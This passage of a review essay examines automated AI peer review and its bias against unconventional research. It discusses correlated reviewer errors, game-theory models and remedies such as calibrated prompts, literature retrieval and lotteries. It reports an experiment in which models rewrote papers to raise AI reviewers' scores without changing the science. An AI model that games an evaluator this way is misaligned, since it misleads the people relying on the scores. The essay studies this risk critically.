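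Averaging several reviews reduces only the errors that reviewers do not share. Suppose each reviewer's score is typically off by 2 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of four reviews is typically off by 1 point. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four is typically off by about 1.6 points, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 1.4. Baumann and colleagues call this a difference between distributed and centralised error. They connect it with *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This can make decisions worse overall even if each decision looks reasonable.

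To tell whether two models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, researchers need cases with known answers. They can then check how often both models are wrong about the same thing. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound passages, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both object to only 1% of those passages. If they both object to 8%, most of their mistakes are shared.

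In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong signs in equations, numbers that did not add up and false statements about what a cited paper had found. Twelve automated reviewers then read the altered papers, as well as clean copies to check for false alarms.

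The models differed widely in what they caught. Given a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have caught nearly half of all the errors while Gemini missed them. Long, detailed instructions narrowed the range to 37.3–61.3%, so part of the difference came from how thoroughly each model looked.

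However, without tools, none of the three models found more than 22.2% of the false statements about cited astrophysics papers with either prompt, so any two of them must have missed more than half of these errors in common. In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude found nearly 60% with the detailed instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. If so, models are most likely to miss the same errors when they have little knowledge of the relevant literature, as may happen with papers that draw on obscure sources.

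But overlooking errors makes a paper look better than it is, and most of the reviewers raised few false alarms. The test also left out novelty and importance, because nobody can plant a known amount of either in a paper. It can therefore show whether models miss the same errors, but not whether they share a taste in papers.

A simulation described in *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, a 2026 conference abstract, used data from a large computer science conference and replaced a growing share of the human reviewers with language models. The models' reviews were more positive and more alike than the human ones. As the models' share grew, the simulated conference accepted more papers on applications and fewer on foundational and critical topics. The abstract doesn't give the size of this shift, and a change in topics is not necessarily a mistake. But the shift fits the low scores that *LLM-REVal*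 found for papers on critical subjects, and it apparently occurred even when people still wrote some of the reviews.

### Authors adapt to a shared reviewer

Authors who know which model will judge their work can revise it to suit that model. When Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite papers to earn higher scores, the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, an increase of 6.5%.

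The increase is large compared with the usual variation between pairs of papers, but it may be weak evidence about the effects of automated reviewing. A language model tends to impose its own style on whatever it rewrites, and the experiment had no control group of papers that a model had polished without seeing a review or aiming for a score. Real authors would also use a wider range of models and instructions. The research hadn't changed, so only the presentation converged.

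Baumann and colleagues worry that this could still discourage unconventional work, because the reviewer would influence how people write as well as which papers are accepted. Like a preference for typical text, that influence would mainly hurt papers with an unusual form.

Authors also gain more from this kind of adaptation when reviewing is centralised. An author who learns what pleases one human reviewer gains little, because the next paper will go to someone else. In the laundering experiment, the same rewriting instructions raised scores from all three reviewing models.

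### Grant proposals written with a model

The best evidence that ideas are converging, and not just wording, comes from a study of American research funding led by Yifan Qian and Dashun Wang. The study concerns how people write proposals, not automated review. Qian told Northwestern University that, as far as the team knows, both agencies involved rely on human reviewers.

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 1,600 confidential proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from two large universities, including unfunded proposals. It also analyses the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards.

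Like Sharma and colleagues, they used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model. To measure distinctiveness, they converted each abstract into a vector and calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked the abstracts within each year, with a low rank meaning a proposal closely resembles recently funded work.

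Proposals and awards with more signs of language model use were less distinctive at both NSF and NIH. An increase in use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The analysis compared proposals by the same scientist, so the result can't be explained simply by conventional researchers using models more.

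To check whether style alone explained this, the team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. The wording changed a lot, but average distinctiveness barely did. This suggests that the less distinctive proposals contained more familiar ideas. In the laundering experiment, by contrast, rewriting alone made papers more alike, though the two teams used different measures and gave their models different instructions.

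High use was also associated with a higher chance of NIH funding, by about 4 percentage points, but with no significant difference at NSF. NIH projects with high use produced about 5% more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones. These early results cover only the first year or two after each award.

Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations, which do not show that language models made the proposals more conventional. They acknowledge that scientists may turn to a model more often when a project is already routine. They also relate the use of models to distinctiveness and to funding separately, so the study does not show that NIH funded these proposals because they were more familiar. Clearer writing could have helped the proposals win funding too. Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that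 a model helps applicants fit that pattern.

If that is right, a field can drift towards familiar ideas even if people still do all the reviewing. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian describes a conflict between individual and collective interests, because a model may help each applicant but make the pool of ideas more uniform. Automated reviewers could strengthen this drift if they also prefer familiar proposals, but the study included no automated reviewers, so it could not test this.

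### When authors and reviewers reinforce each other

Liu and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to ask whether such a drift could sustain itself. In an evolutionary game, people gradually switch to whichever strategy currently works better, and each switch can change which strategy works best for everyone else.

Authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, which they design to get past reviewers, and *exploratory* research, which is less certain to be recognised. Reviewers choose between *careful* assessment, which checks the important claims, and *proxy* assessment, which relies on easily spotted signs of quality. People and machines can use any of these strategies. For example, a person who skims for familiar features is a proxy reviewer, and a model that checks the code could be a careful one.

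Let *x* be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research, and *y* the share of reviews that are proxy assessments. An author's payoff is the benefit of acceptance times the chance of acceptance, minus the cost of the research:

payoff = *B* × [(1 − *y*) × *p*(careful) + *y* × *p*(proxy)] − *c*

Here *p*(careful) and *p*(proxy) are the chances of acceptance under each kind of review. Subtracting the exploratory payoff from the acceptance-oriented one gives the authors' incentive to play safe, and a similar calculation gives the reviewers' incentive to cut corners:

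authors' incentive = α + β*y*

reviewers' incentive = γ + κ*x*

A positive β means that acceptance-oriented research gains an advantage as proxy reviewing spreads. A positive κ means that proxy reviewing becomes more tempting as acceptance-oriented papers multiply, because they add to the workload and proxy reviewing saves time on each one. The shares then change at these rates, where ρ reflects how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors:

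change in *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(α + β*y*)

change in *y* = ρ*y*(1 − *y*)(γ + κ*x*)

In the main example, Liu and colleagues set the benefit of acceptance at 1 and chose the other values as follows.

| Type of research | Cost | Accepted by careful review | Accepted by proxy review | Payoff if all review is careful | Payoff if all review is proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.1 | 45% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
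| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

These values make α −0.1 and β 0.4, so acceptance-oriented research is the better choice for authors once more than a quarter of reviews are proxy assessments (*y* = 0.25). For reviewers, the example sets γ at −0.2 and κ at 0.4, so proxy reviewing is the better choice once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research (*x* = 0.5).

The game between authors and reviewers has two stable outcomes. In the first, all authors do exploratory research and all reviewers review carefully. In the second, all authors do acceptance-oriented research and all reviewers rely on proxies. The field reaches the first outcome if the shares of acceptance-oriented authors and proxy reviewers both start below their thresholds, and the second if both start above. If only one share starts above its threshold, authors and reviewers at first move in opposite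 directions, and the result depends on the starting shares and on which group adjusts faster. Once a field has settled into either outcome, no individual gains by switching alone. In the second outcome, a careful reviewer does extra work for no reward, and an exploratory author faces reviewers who prefer something else.

Both outcomes have a 65% acceptance rate, so counting publications would not distinguish them. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper a value of 0.6. The good outcome therefore yields 0.65 units of value per submission (0.65 × 1) and the bad one 0.39 (0.65 × 0.6), which is 40% less.

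This loss comes entirely from the assumed value of 0.6. When Liu and colleagues raise it to 1.2, authors and reviewers behave the same way, but the supposedly bad outcome produces more value than the good one, 0.78 compared with 0.65. The researchers call all the inputs illustrative and do not present the game as a forecast for any conference.

The trap depends on a different assumption, that authors and reviewers reinforce each other. When Liu and colleagues set κ to zero, so that authors' papers no longer affected reviewers' incentives, the field moved to careful reviewing from both starting points they tested. The same happened when they reversed the sign of β. Neither number has been measured, and κ could plausibly be zero or negative if software makes papers easier to check or if the number of reviewers grows with submissions.

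The good outcome also depends on a favourable assumption. In the example, careful reviewers accept exploratory work 20 percentage points more often than acceptance-oriented work. If they accepted both at 55%, researchers would always do better with acceptance-oriented work because it takes fewer resources, and the field would end up in the bad outcome even if nearly all reviewing were careful at the start. The evidence on human reviewers gives little support for a 20-point preference. Boudreau's experiment found lower scores for highly novel proposals, and Huang found that ICLR's reviewers were indifferent to how disruptive a paper would turn out to be. Exploratory work in the game is not quite the same as novel or disruptive work, but a field may need more than careful reviewers to keep people doing exploratory work.

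Making papers easier to produce can also remove the incentive for exploratory work, even if reviewing doesn't get worse. When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers as exploratory ones, aiming for acceptance was the better strategy no matter how careful the reviewers were. This may be the most relevant result for automated research, since a system like The AI Scientist can increase one kind of output much faster than the other.

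There is little real-world evidence yet of the feedback the game describes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help from them. The assignment had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Since neither policy let a model judge the paper, the experiment did not test what happens when a model's judgement replaces a person's.

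## What would make an automated reviewer fairer to unusual work?

Researchers have tried retraining automated reviewers, changing their instructions and giving them earlier papers to compare with a submission. Some of these changes bring the reviewers closer to expert opinion or make their scores more realistic, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on unconventional papers as a group. The most promising approach is probably to have machines check a paper's correctness and people judge its importance. The best evidence from unconventional work comes from an Austrian grant programme that relies on people and a lottery.

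### Training on expert ratings

Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated, so it didn't matter whether that scientist was generous or harsh. The model gives each idea a score, *r*, and a standard formula called Bradley–Terry turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

*P*(A rated above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

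If idea A scores 1.5 and idea B scores 0.5, the model gives a 73% probability that the scientist preferred A. Training raises the probability the model gives to the choices scientists made. Bao and colleagues also added a margin proportional to the gap between the two ratings, which trains the model to separate an 8 from a 3 by more than an 8 from a 7. The model produces separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and learning all three together did not reduce its accuracy on any of them.

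Each scientist had rated five ideas, and the team trained the model only on the four pairs of ideas that were adjacent in each scientist's ranking. Adding the remaining pairs made the model memorise its training data, so it got about 90% of its training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones.

The biology version's 69% accuracy on novelty isn't directly comparable to the 61% agreement between human reviewers, because those reviewers were judging whole papers, from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The model also has an advantage over any single reviewer because it can learn the average taste of thousands of scientists, which usually predicts one person's opinion better than another individual's opinion does. A fairer test would have a second scientist rate the same ideas.

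Such a model may also reproduce scientists' caution, depending partly on how people use its scores. Suppose a bold idea rates 8 for novelty and 3 for probability, and a safer one rates 4 and 6. With the weights that scientists implicitly used when deciding what to adopt (0.12 for novelty and 0.31 for probability), the safer idea scores higher, 2.34 to 1.89. With equal weights, the bold idea scores higher, 11 to 10. A funder that keeps the two scores separate can choose its own weights.

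Separate scores remove only some of the caution. Scientists tended to rate ideas like their own as more likely to be true, so a model that copies their probability ratings may still mark down unfamiliar ideas. That tendency would partly reflect expertise and partly habit, and the ratings can't be used to separate the two. The ideas in the training and test pairs also all came from language models, so the 69% is weak evidence about unusual ideas from people. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can learn a field's current taste much more easily than it can copy the way scientists keep revising their criteria as the field changes.

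### Telling the model how to use the scale

Akella and colleagues tried a much simpler remedy for inflated scores by explaining the scale in the prompt. They described a paper scoring 1 to 3 as fundamentally flawed and one scoring 6 or 7 as solid but not exceptional. They told the model that most papers, "even good ones", belong between 4 and 7, that only 5% deserve an 8 or more, and that it should reserve 9 and 10 for "paradigm-shifting work".

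After Akella and colleagues gave the models new instructions, the average error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points on 339 papers, and a Qwen model's fell from 2.78 to 1.85 on 976. Both improved most on the papers that human reviewers had rated lowest. However, the researchers also set the models to reason for longer and let them write much longer answers, so the new instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

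They also report that alignment with human judgments did not improve, which can happen even when error drops a lot. Suppose human reviewers give three papers 3, 5 and 7, and a model gives all of them a 7. Its average error is 2 points. If a new prompt makes it give all of them a 5, the error falls to 1.33, but the scores still don't distinguish the papers.

The study doesn't report whether the new prompt changed the models' tendency to score disruptive papers lower. Reserving the top scores for paradigm-shifting work could help such papers, but only if the model recognises them. Otherwise the prompt lowers their scores like those of other papers. If the passing score stays the same, some sound but unusual papers that used to pass because the reviewer was lenient will now fail, much as sound proposals did when Ho and colleagues used a strict prompt.

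### Looking up earlier work before judging novelty

Reviewers sometimes dismiss a paper as "not novel enough" without naming the work it supposedly repeats. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has to find that work before it judges a paper's novelty.

Software extracts the submission's title, abstract and bibliography, and the sentences that cite other papers. The system looks up the cited papers in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and GPT-4.1 writes five more search queries to find relevant papers the authors didn't cite. The system removes anything published after the submission and ranks the remaining papers by how similar their titles and abstracts are to the submission's. A language model then reorders them based on methods, problems and claims of novelty, and keeps the top 20.

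GPT-4.1 summarises what each of these papers did and claimed, and maps how they relate to each other. It then compares each of the submission's claimed contributions with the closest earlier work, and is instructed to check the submission's account of that work independently. Finally, it writes a one-paragraph assessment with citations.

Afzal and colleagues tested the system on 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty at length. They compared human reviewers' assessments with those of the system, a second human reviewer, and three existing systems. The first, OpenReviewer, is a model trained on 79,000 expert reviews. The second, DeepReviewer, combines a trained model with a literature search. The third, Scideator, generates research ideas and labels each one novel or not novel.

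| Assessment compared with a human reviewer's | Similar reasoning | Same conclusion | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System by Afzal and colleagues | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Scideator | 23.7% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |

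The system's lead over human reviewers is probably exaggerated. GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the human reviewers' scattered comments into the reference versions, and then judged how well the two matched. The team also designed the prompt by studying these same 182 papers, and the prompt made most of the difference, raising agreement on conclusions from 24.7% to 71.5%. When three doctoral students compared assessments themselves, the system's advantage was respectable but much smaller than the table suggests. They preferred its assessment to a human reviewer's 36% of the time and called 41% of the comparisons ties.

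The last two columns matter more for unusual work. The system was rarely more negative about novelty than the human reviewer, so it is unlikely to dismiss many papers that people found original. OpenReviewer was more negative almost exactly as often as a second human reviewer, though it agreed with people less about individual papers. This fits the worry that a model trained on past reviews learns the reviewers' general severity more easily than their judgement.

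The search is the system's weak point when a paper combines distant fields. If a paper applies the mathematics of epidemics to computer failures, the 20 most similar papers may all be about computer failures, and the system could miss a relevant result in epidemiology. Afzal and colleagues concede that applying the same criteria to every paper might miss paradigm-shifting contributions, and they did not test the system on such papers separately. Retrieval can protect authors from a false claim that someone has already done their work, but many unorthodox papers are obviously new, and their reviewers instead doubt that the work is worth doing, which retrieval does not address.

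### Checking correctness without judging taste

A machine can check some kinds of correctness in the same way for conventional and unconventional papers. The clearest case is a formal proof, which mathematicians write in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify every step. The program accepts any proof in which each step follows, however ugly or eccentric the proof is.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with formal proofs in Lean. No conference could quickly find enough specialists to check so many results by hand. A program can do most of the checking for the manuscripts with formal proofs, so experts can spend their time on what the results mean. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

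After a program verifies a proof in Lean, someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the paper, because the program will accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement. The check also can't show that a theorem is interesting. Most research can't be checked this way at all. A field study or a historical argument depends on evidence and interpretation that nobody can reduce to formal steps.

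An automated reviewer can check experiments by rerunning the authors' code and inspecting the records of how they reached their results. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor's accuracy rose from chance to 74% once it had the code and logs. Such records could especially help an author with a surprising result, because a sceptical reviewer can examine them as well as the result's plausibility. But the auditor still made many mistakes, and Baumann and colleagues note that current tools for finding errors in papers can have false positive rates as high as 35%. An unfamiliar method may well trigger more false alarms than a familiar one.

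Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, separates two uses of automated checks. "Integrity filtering" tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance by looking for invented citations or numbers that the paper's own code doesn't reproduce. "Epistemic filtering" judges how good the science is by signals such as replication, robustness or preregistration. Hullman thinks current models suit the first use, but argues that researchers keep moving from the first to the second without showing that the signals deserve so much trust.

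Whether a result replicates is an imperfect guide to whether it is true. A false result can replicate reliably if every test shares the same flaw, such as test answers that leaked into the training data, and a real effect can fail to replicate if the study is too small. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much a reviewer would gain from knowing that a result had replicated or was statistically significant. Both facts helped in judging how strong an effect was relative to the noise, but neither improved on the reviewer's default assumption about whether the reported effect went in the right direction.

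Checks like these can also seem neutral but disadvantage unusual work. Requiring analyses to be registered in advance penalises exploratory research, whose authors don't yet know what they are looking for. Requiring a method to beat its rivals under nearly every variation of the test penalises ideas that work very well in some conditions and badly in others. Hullman suggests that the second requirement might have discouraged early work on language models.

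Hullman wants the developers of each check to specify what it is meant to reveal, which decision it should affect, when it would mislead and how authors are likely to adapt to it. For unconventional papers, the list of cases where the check would mislead is probably the most useful part. With that list, a reviewer would know that a theoretical paper with no code hasn't failed a reproducibility test, because the test doesn't apply.

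### Keeping people in the decision

A model can also comment on a human review instead of writing one. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, which Baumann and colleagues cite as a good example of how to test such tools. Of the reviewers who received feedback from the model, 27% updated their reviews. Such a tool could prompt a reviewer who wrote "nobody does it this way" to identify an actual error. It is unknown whether this would make reviewers fairer to unusual papers, since a model could just as easily lead them to request the standard experiments.

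Two experiments in 2026 are testing other ways to use AI in peer review. NeurIPS is offering volunteer reviewers a language model inside the reviewing site. Each of their papers is randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no model, a model with minimal guidance on how to use it, or a model with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to their human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews were. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), taking part does not affect decisions on papers.

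No results from either experiment appear to be public yet. The NeurIPS design is more informative about unusual work because random assignment would let researchers compare how the same kind of paper fares with and without a model. But it measures area chairs' opinions of review quality, and a thorough, polite review can still undervalue an unusual paper. Authors and reviewers also have to consent, so the papers may not be typical.

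ICML kept its model out of acceptance decisions. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline, and ICML says reviewers and chairs could not see this feedback. Such feedback can't get a paper rejected, and authors can ignore advice based on a misunderstanding of their work. It could still nudge them towards conventional papers if they assume that human reviewers will raise the same objections.

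Another option is to let models decide the cases where they agree and send the rest to people. This works only if the models disagree about the papers they get wrong. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 30 out of 100 good but unusual papers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both reject about 9 and disagree about 42, which go to a person. If 25 of their mistakes are the same, they disagree about only 10, and the conference loses 25 good papers that no person reviewed. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated far more closely with each other than with human scores, so disagreement between models is a poor way to find the papers that need human review.

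Models' own confidence is no better, because the ones that Akella and colleagues tested were confident about nearly everything. Perplexity, which they also measured, might be a more useful signal. It is roughly how many words a model is choosing between at each step as it writes. For gpt-oss-120b the median was 1.24, so in most reviews there was little uncertainty about the next word, but for 6.2% of papers the figure was 1.6 or more. Akella and colleagues suggest that these papers departed from patterns familiar to the model. A conference could send such papers to a specialist, though nobody has checked whether they were actually unusual or whether the model scored them less accurately. The Qwen model's perplexity hardly varied, so the signal wouldn't work for every model.

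A simpler safeguard would be for people to read a random sample of the papers that the models scored low. This would rescue only a few papers, but it would show the organisers how many good papers they were losing and what kind.

### A separate route for risky ideas

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which has run since 2019, funds only risky proposals, so reviewers don't have to weigh them against safe ones. Vingre, one of the programme's evaluators, describes the process in *Funding high-risk research*. The fund's scientific board first checks that each anonymous proposal is both risky and scientifically plausible. An international jury then decides which proposals enter the lottery. The grants range from €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, which limits the cost of failure.

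About a quarter of grant recipients said their projects had failed to achieve their original objectives. Vingre takes this as evidence that the programme funds research whose outcome is really uncertain. Most of these researchers had no trouble publishing, even when their hypothesis turned out to be wrong, because they could report a new method or an unexpected finding. Citations to the funded projects also varied more than citations to the fund's conventional grants. A funder of risky research should expect this, but the wider spread doesn't show that the best projects were better, because it could also come from having more failures.

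In interviews, researchers said they felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas to this programme than to conventional grant schemes, where they felt they had to write as if there were no risks. This may matter as much as the lottery, because an automated reviewer can't correct for proposals that nobody submits. The fund (FWF) says in its account of the evaluation that it is considering anonymous review or random selection among equally qualified applications for its other programmes. Its planned changes depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

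A conference or funder could combine an automated reviewer with a lottery. Suppose an unfamiliar proposal deserves 8 out of 10, but the model's uncertainty lowers its score to 5.9, just below the passing score of 6. If every proposal above 5.5 entered a draw that funded 40% of the entries, this proposal's chance would rise from zero to 40%. But an excellent familiar proposal that scored 7.4 would go from certain funding to a 40% chance, and some mediocre proposals would win. Funding the highest-scoring proposals outright and drawing lots among the rest would reduce that problem. The lottery would still not help an unusual proposal that the model scored far below 5.5.

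### Should conferences hold back?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They set two minimum conditions for automating judgement. The system must preserve the variety of opinion among human reviewers, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They also want venues to test a system against manipulation, confirm that its false alarm rate is acceptable, and publish its prompts and model versions. A system that passed would still leave open who is accountable for its mistakes.

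Baumann and colleagues still accept automated help with tasks whose results a person can quickly verify, such as spotting formatting errors or invented references. They argue that the prospect of better models doesn't justify using a system that fails now. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

The case for using machines at scale starts with the number of submissions. Hullman describes a possible "death spiral", in which overworked reviewers make less reliable decisions, which encourages authors to submit more weak papers, which overworks the reviewers further. Machines can run checks on every paper, including checks that volunteer reviewers don't have time to do. Supporters of automation say this would free people to judge which research is new and important. If that happened, unusual papers would benefit, because reviewers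 with more time are more likely to work through an unfamiliar argument.

Hullman agrees that manipulation is a serious problem but thinks Baumann and colleagues have set an impossible standard. Authors will adapt to any signal that a machine rewards, because no fixed set of signals captures good science. Hullman therefore thinks venues should decide openly which distortions they will accept. Hullman also doesn't think that giving a human the final say solves the problem. People tend to rely too heavily on what a system shows them, and if a tool's developers can't explain what a warning means for a paper's quality, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to work it out.

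The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept simple integrity checks and object to unexamined models judging quality. Hullman's objection to the standard on manipulation is convincing, but it supports measuring how easily authors can game a system, which Baumann and colleagues also want. For judgements of quality, Baumann and colleagues' case for waiting is stronger, because a venue can add a model later much more easily than it can recover the good papers that a biased model rejected.

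Waiting also has a downside for unusual papers, because it leaves them with overworked human reviewers who may mark down novelty too. Neither of the two minimum conditions would directly protect these papers. A group of automated reviewers could write varied reviews and resist every attempt at manipulation, yet all give low scores to a sound paper because it has no experiments.
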